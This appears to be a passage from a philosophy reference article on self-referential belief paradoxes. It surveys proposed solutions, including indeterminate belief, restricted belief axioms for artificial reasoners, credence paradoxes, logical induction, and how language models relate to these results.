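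Caie objects that dilemmas make rational criticism unfair. If we criticise an agent for its beliefs, there should be some other set of beliefs that it ought to have had and that would have spared it the criticism. An agent in a dilemma has no such set. Caie admits that the theory of choice has precedents for dilemmas. In a well-known example, a man must spend tomorrow in Damascus or Aleppo, and he knows that Death, an excellent predictor, has already arranged to be in whichever city he chooses. Once he has decided on either city, he has reason to think the other would have been better. But game theorists often respond to such cases by adding options, such as letting chance decide, and Caie hopes for a similar escape for Alpha.

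Brouwer answers the charge of unfairness by distinguishing what is impermissible from what is blameworthy. An agent that cannot avoid irrationality is still irrational, but we should not blame it. Similarly, a chess player whose every legal move loses the game is not at fault for making a losing move. Brouwer must therefore give up the principle that "ought" implies "can", but can keep the weaker idea that nobody is to blame for what they could not avoid, which seems to account for most of the appeal of Caie's objection.

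Brouwer's own example, the Rejecter, is the proposition "I reject this proposition". Rejecting a proposition means taking a stand against it, and a person who suspends judgment neither accepts nor rejects it. Brouwer assumes that it is never rational to both accept and reject the same thing, and that an ideal agent is fully aware of its attitudes. This means the agent accepts that it has the attitudes it has, rejects the claim that it has any others, and is right whenever it accepts that it accepts or rejects something.

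If such an agent accepts the Rejecter, it accepts that it rejects the Rejecter, and since it is right about this, it also rejects the Rejecter. If the agent rejects the Rejecter, it is aware of doing so and accepts that it rejects the Rejecter, which amounts to accepting the Rejecter. If the agent does neither, it rejects the claim that it rejects the Rejecter. That claim is the Rejecter, so the agent rejects the Rejecter after all, and the second case applies.

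This example is awkward for dialetheists. They can accept both a proposition and its negation, so asserting the negation doesn't show that they disagree with someone. They express disagreement by rejecting the proposition instead, which works only if rejecting it excludes accepting it. Brouwer concludes, without accepting any true contradictions, that even ideal agents cannot avoid some irrationality.

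A remaining worry is that a single dilemma might imply that you ought to do everything. In the standard logic of obligation, if you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both. So in a dilemma you ought to do something contradictory, and every other obligation follows from that. Hughes reports that many defenders of dilemmas deny that obligations combine in this way, and the preface paradox gives them some independent support. Even if an author ought to believe each claim in her book, it does not seem to follow that she ought to believe they are all true.

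### Indeterminate belief and indeterminate norms

Caie's preferred solution, which he developed further in 2012, keeps all three norms but gives up the law of excluded middle (the principle that either a statement or its negation is true) for the statement "Alpha believes S". The original argument was that Alpha breaks a norm if it believes S and also if it does not. If it is indeterminate whether Alpha believes S, we cannot assume that either case holds, so the argument fails. Indeterminate belief differs from suspended judgment, because someone who suspends judgment about S definitely does not believe it.

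If having a belief means having something like a sentence stored in one's head, it is hard to see how a belief could be neither present nor absent. Caie points to another picture that leaves room for indeterminacy. On this picture, a belief state as a whole divides the ways the world might be into those it leaves open and those it rules out, and each belief need not correspond to a separate item in the mind. Caie adds that, other things being equal, we should describe an agent's mind in the way that makes it most rational. For someone who already rejects excluded middle because of the liar paradox, this favours describing Alpha's belief as indeterminate.

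Brouwer doubts that this description fits what happens when people think about such sentences. They become confused, but a confused person may still not believe the sentence, just as they didn't before they came across it. A more serious objection uses the proposition "I determinately reject this proposition". Suppose an agent's attitude to it is indeterminate. Then the agent does not determinately reject it. An ideal agent would be aware of this and would determinately reject the claim that it determinately rejects the proposition. But that claim is the proposition itself, so the agent determinately rejects it after all, and the paradox returns.

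A defender can reply that it is indeterminate whether the agent's attitude is indeterminate. According to Brouwer, this reply at most makes it indeterminate whether the agent is irrational, which is less than the solution was meant to achieve. Leonard sees a further problem, since repeating the reply at each level seems to require an endless series of mental states: indeterminate belief, indeterminately indeterminate belief, and so on.

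Leonard's own proposal moves the indeterminacy from Alpha's mind to the norms. There is a definite fact about whether Alpha believes the sentence, but it is indeterminate which attitude rationality permits or requires. Leonard models this on supervaluationism, a theory of vague words. If a colour patch lies on the border between red and orange, only some acceptable ways of drawing the line count it as red. "The patch is red or not red" is true on all of them, so the law of excluded middle still holds, even though it is indeterminate which half is true. Similarly, there are several acceptable ways of resolving the conflict between Alpha's norms, only some of which permit Alpha to believe the sentence.

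This avoids the strange mental states, and Alpha is never determinately irrational, but it is never determinately rational either. Under the possibility norm, an agent that has met every demand so far should have some way of meeting them all, whereas Leonard can guarantee only that Alpha will not determinately break one. His view gives an agent no more guidance than Priest's or Brouwer's on whether to believe the sentence, though it does avoid the verdict that whatever the agent does is wrong.

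## Can an agent that reasons about its own beliefs avoid the paradox?

A philosopher can leave open what Alpha should believe about S, but the designer of an artificial reasoner has to choose which principles to build in. In the 1980s and 1990s, several AI researchers wanted to write these principles in first-order logic, the standard logic of "all" and "some", with belief as an ordinary predicate. Bolander's *From Logic Programming Semantics to the Consistency of Syntactical Treatments of Knowledge and Belief* gives the example "agent 1 believes that it knows everything agent 2 knows", which a belief operator could not express. Because of Thomason's theorem, anyone who wanted a belief predicate had to weaken some other assumption.

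### Restricting the axioms

In 1988 Jim des Rivières and Hector Levesque kept all of Thomason's conditions but applied them only to a limited class of sentences, called regular. We build regular sentences from sentences that do not mention belief. We can combine these with "not", "and" and "some", and we can put a regular formula in quotation marks and say that the agent believes it. The belief predicate never applies to a variable that could stand for any sentence. "There is a number that the agent believes to be Mike's telephone number" is regular, and so is "Agent 1 believes that agent 2 is right about when the train leaves". "The user believes that the system says only what it believes" is not, because "what it believes" covers sentences of every kind.

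S is not regular either. It cannot contain its own quotation, which would be longer than S, so it refers to itself by describing how to construct S. The agent's language still includes S, but the axioms do not apply to S. For instance, self-trust no longer gives "if I believe S, then S", the first step of Thomason's proof.

Bolander proves the restricted axioms consistent by tracing which sentences depend on which. The truth of "not φ" depends on φ, and the truth of "the agent believes φ" can be made to depend on φ too. If we start from a regular sentence and follow these dependencies, we always reach sentences that do not mention belief, so we can settle their truth values first and work back. We can't do this with S, because its dependencies lead back to S itself. In the resulting model, the agent believes a regular sentence exactly when that sentence is true, so the agent has consistent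 beliefs and perfect introspection about regular sentences.

Michael Morreau and Sarit Kraus enlarged the class in 1998 to allow some general claims about beliefs. The user can then believe that the system says only what it believes, but in Bolander's model such a claim covers only regular sentences. Bolander also defines a wider class, in which the belief predicate may apply to an unrestricted variable as long as the predicate is not inside a negation. This class still excludes S, because S denies that the agent believes something.

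Perlis objected to this kind of restriction. Axioms about belief should rest on an idea of what belief is, and if that idea supports an axiom for ordinary sentences, it should support it for all sentences unless it also gives a reason for an exception. There is such a reason for self-trust, since "if I believe S, then S" amounts to "I do not believe S". A reason to exempt S from closure is harder to find. An agent that can follow a two-line argument about trains should be able to follow one about S, but the restricted axioms do not require it to.

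### Self-reference with belief operators

Many researchers avoided the problem by using operators. Perlis argued that this worked only because the operator languages were too weak for an intelligent reasoner. People often talk about changing the words in a sentence. For example, a listener might explain that "Mr Smith is here" was confusing and that the name "John" would have made it clear. A program must be able to represent such substitutions to explain why it chose one wording over another.

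Suppose we add an operator Sub, where Sub(P, Q, A) asserts the sentence we get by replacing every occurrence of A in P, except the last, with Q. Take any sentence P and let E be the sentence Sub(¬Sub(P, P, P), ¬Sub(P, P, P), P). Then E asserts the sentence we get by replacing the first two Ps in ¬Sub(P, P, P) with ¬Sub(P, P, P). That sentence is ¬E, so E is equivalent to its own negation.

This contradiction is a form of the liar and does not involve belief, so a defender of operators could blame the unrestricted use of Sub. But Perlis also considered a weaker form of substitution that is consistent in ordinary first-order logic, and proved that adding it to the standard operator logic of knowledge produces a contradiction. Besides closure, the proof needs only the principles that whatever the agent knows is true and that the agent knows everything provable. Ghari's fixed points have a similar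 effect on operators for belief.

Perlis's own consistent theory defines an agent's beliefs as the statements it can prove. Like the agent whose beliefs are the theorems of Peano arithmetic, this agent keeps closure and positive introspection but lacks general self-trust. Perlis was dissatisfied with the theory because its definition of "provable" is fixed in advance. When the agent learns something it could not have proved, the definition still covers only its old beliefs.

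A small example shows why this is hard to repair. Suppose an agent has exactly two beliefs and notices this. If it comes to believe "I have exactly two beliefs", it has three, and the new one is false. The weaker belief "I have at least two beliefs" would stay true. Perlis concluded that an agent can have a complete picture of itself only as it was before it formed the picture. S poses a similar problem because forming a belief about S changes the fact that S describes.

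### Giving up positive introspection

*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (Ahrenbach, 2024) starts from a theorem that Martin Löb proved about arithmetic in 1955. Applied to belief, the theorem covers agents that satisfy closure and positive introspection, believe everything provable and can form self-referential sentences. Such an agent can believe "if I believe φ, then φ", and so trust itself about φ, only if it already believes φ.

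If we add the principle that the agent's beliefs are consistent, we can prove that the agent does not believe 0 = 1. We can then also prove that if the agent believes 0 = 1, then 0 = 1, because a conditional is true when its first half is false. The agent believes this conditional, so by Löb's theorem it believes 0 = 1, and its beliefs are inconsistent. The most widely used logic of belief contains all these principles, which are the ones in Égré's theorem.

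Ahrenbach gives up positive introspection, and also negative introspection, because together with the other axioms it would imply positive introspection. Ahrenbach keeps the remaining assumptions and adds an axiom called Reasonable Belief, under which an agent does not believe φ if it believes that it does not know φ. The logic also covers knowledge. The agent knows only truths, believes everything it knows, and knows everything provable.

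Ahrenbach shows that Löb's theorem does not follow from these axioms. That is not enough to make room for S, however:

1. Suppose the agent knows S. Then S is true, and the agent believes S. But if it believes S, then S is false. So the agent does not know S.
2. Step 1 is a proof, so the agent believes that it does not know S.
3. By Reasonable Belief, the agent does not believe S.
4. Step 3 proves S, so the agent knows S after all, which contradicts step 1.

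Ahrenbach's second logic has a weaker axiom, under which an agent does not believe φ if it knows that it does not know φ. The same argument works there, because the agent knows step 1 as well as believing it.

Closure, consistency and belief in everything provable are compatible with S if the axioms about knowledge are dropped. An agent can meet all three conditions if it is wrong about what it believes, like the agent in Yamada's models that believes Moore's sentence.

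### Credences

An agent with degrees of belief, or credences, could be half confident of S, but the paradox returns if the sentence is about credence. Let C be the sentence "My credence in C is below 0.5". Suppose the agent knows its own credences exactly and they are coherent, meaning they obey the laws of probability.

If the agent's credence in C is 0.3, it is certain that its credence is below 0.5. It is therefore certain that C is true, so its credence should be 1. If its credence is 0.7, it is certain that C is false, so its credence should be 0. A credence of exactly 0.5 is not below 0.5, so it should also be 0. But a credence of 0 makes C true, and a credence of 1 makes it false, so no credence is stable.

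Caie uses a threshold of 0.9 and a sentence that says Alpha's credence in its truth is not above 0.9. If Alpha's credence in the sentence is 0.95, Alpha is certain that this credence is above 0.9 and should have credence 0 in the sentence. If Alpha's credence is 0.9 or lower, it should be 1. Caie derives this conflict from two norms. An agent should be at least as confident of what follows from a claim as of the claim itself, and its credences in a claim and its negation should add up to 1. The conflict still arises if the second norm only requires the two credences to add up to no more than 1, so the paradox also affects theories of evidence that allow an agent to have little confidence in either a claim or its negation.

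The argument requires exact self-knowledge. One common reason for holding that rational people mostly know what they believe is that anyone who did not could be led into a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. Roush (2016) argues in *Knowledge of Our Own Beliefs* that even large failures of self-knowledge need not lead to such losses, as long as the agent relates its credences to its beliefs about them in the right way. If that is correct, an agent could escape the paradox by being unsure of its own credence, without that uncertainty exposing it to sure losses.

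Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, instead weakens the coherence requirement. Bowen argues that a rational agent should suspend judgment about sentences like C, and represents this attitude by an imprecise credence, which is a set of numbers rather than a single number. This proposal has difficulty with sentences that mention the new attitude, such as "Either I suspend judgment about this sentence or my credence in it is below 0.5". An agent that suspends judgment and knows that it does can see that the sentence is true. Bowen accepts this problem and proposes that the agent's attitude should then be indeterminate, which resembles Caie's treatment of belief in S.

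*Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb 2022) shows how little self-knowledge it takes to produce an inconsistency. Its basic system makes probability a predicate of sentences, adopts the usual rules for finite combinations of sentences, and gives probability 1 to everything the system proves. This system is consistent, but it becomes inconsistent if we add positive introspection as an axiom, so that an agent with credence 1 in φ also has credence 1 that it has credence 1 in φ.

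The reasoning is the same as in Égré's theorem, with "believe" in S read as "have credence 1 in". But here the laws of probability include consistency, so one cannot drop it as a separate assumption.

Adding either negative introspection or its converse also produces a contradiction. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that the results apply when these principles are axioms, in which case the agent is certain of them. The results do not rule out an agent whose credences happen to conform to positive introspection but that is not certain they do.

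The paradox also undermines a principle of trust in one's own present credences: given that my credence in φ is some number a, my credence in φ should be a. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen thought this uncontroversial. But given that my credence in S is 1, S is false, so my conditional credence in S should be 0, whereas the principle requires 1. The principle can hold only if I am certain that my credence in S is not 1. But then I am certain of S, so my credence in it is 1, contrary to what I was certain of.

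### Logical induction

The most developed attempt to build a reasoner that can handle such sentences comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a program that assigns a probability to every sentence of a formal language and revises its probabilities each day. A theorem prover slowly supplies it with proved sentences, which it tries to predict in advance. For example, if it can find no shortcut for calculating distant digits of π, it learns to assign a probability of about 10 per cent to the claim that a particular distant digit is 7.

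The probabilities work like market prices. A share in a sentence pays $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a probability of 0.8 means anyone can buy or sell a share for 80 cents. A program is a logical inductor if no efficiently computable trading strategy can make unlimited profits from its prices while risking only a limited loss. If the prices didn't reflect a simple mathematical pattern, a trader who spotted it could keep making money.

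Logical inductors learn about their own probabilities in the same way, but not perfectly. Suppose the question is whether the probability an inductor assigns to a sentence today is between 0.3 and 0.5. In the long run, the inductor becomes nearly certain of the right answer, except when the probability is very close to 0.3 or 0.5. The remaining doubt and the width of the ranges around 0.3 and 0.5 where it can fail both shrink towards zero, but neither has to reach zero on any given day.

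This small inexactness allows the agent to have the right credence in C. For an agent with exact self-knowledge, the right credence is 1 if its actual credence is below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, so the two are never equal. If the agent is slightly unsure of its own credence, the right credence falls steeply but continuously as the actual credence rises, and at some point the two are equal. The construction of a logical inductor relies on the same idea. Traders must respond continuously to prices, and a theorem about continuous functions guarantees that there are prices at which they have nothing to gain.

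An inductor needs time to learn, so the result about paradoxical sentences concerns a series of them, one for each day: "On day n, my probability for this sentence is below p". Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the probability the inductor gives to the nth sentence on day n converges to p as n grows.

They illustrate this with a friend who owns a very precise brain scanner. The friend asks how likely you think it is that "you will assign probability <80% to this claim at precisely 10am tomorrow". If you become confident enough in the claim that your credence is above 80 per cent, the claim looks false, so your confidence should drop. If you become fairly confident that it is false, your credence is below 80 per cent, so the claim looks true and your confidence should rise. As 10am approaches, your credence ends up so close to 80 per cent that you cannot tell whether the scanner will show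 it above or below that figure.

In a logical inductor, traders push the price towards 80 cents by buying shares in the claim when the price is clearly below that and selling when it is clearly above. The price settles where it looks 80 per cent likely to be just under the threshold, which makes a share worth its price. Once the day is over, anyone with enough computing power can calculate the exact price and see whether the claim was true, so there is no need to deny that it is either true or false.

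Something similar holds for S itself if believing a sentence means having a credence of at least, say, 0.99 in it. The inductor's credence in S approaches 0.99. Each day it either believes S or does not, but it cannot tell which, so unlike Alpha, it never sees whether S is true. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) credits the escape from paradox to beliefs being probabilistic. That cannot be the whole explanation, since C defeats any coherent agent that knows its credences exactly.

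Logical inductors also have a form of self-trust. Roughly, given that its future probability for φ will be above 0.95, an inductor assigns φ a probability of at least 0.95, even if its current probability for φ is low. Without exceptions, this principle would fail for the sentence "On that future day, my probability for this sentence will be below 0.5". Given that the future probability will be 0.5 or more, the sentence is false, so the inductor should assign it a probability near 0.

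The self-trust theorem allows for this by replacing the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually as the future probability passes p. The inductor assigns the paradoxical sentence a very low probability conditional on the sentence's future probability being exactly 0.5, but a probability of roughly 0.5 conditional on its future probability being extremely close to 0.5. It can therefore trust its future judgment in general and still recognise that its current judgment is better in a case where the future judgment would defeat itself.

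Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". It uses computing power very inefficiently, and the theorems describe its long-run behavior, with poor bounds on how long that takes to appear. They do not guarantee a sensible answer to a particular paradoxical sentence on a particular day. Coherence, too, is only approximate until the limit, so the inductor departs slightly from both assumptions that make C a paradox.

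### Language models

Language models do not meet the assumptions of Thomason's theorem or of the arguments about credence. It is unclear what would count as a model's beliefs, but if they are the sentences it asserts, they are not closed under logic. A model may assert some premises and deny what follows from them, or change its answer when a user rewords the question. It also lacks the reliable self-knowledge that Alpha has about S. A model's statement of its confidence is itself generated text and need not match the probabilities with which the model chooses its words. A model, like a person, can explain correctly why S is paradoxical without being in Alpha's position. Thomason's argument would still apply to a model, as it does to other agents that are weak at logic, if the model's assertions included basic arithmetic, an accurate account of what it asserts, and the claim that whatever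 follows from its assertions is true.
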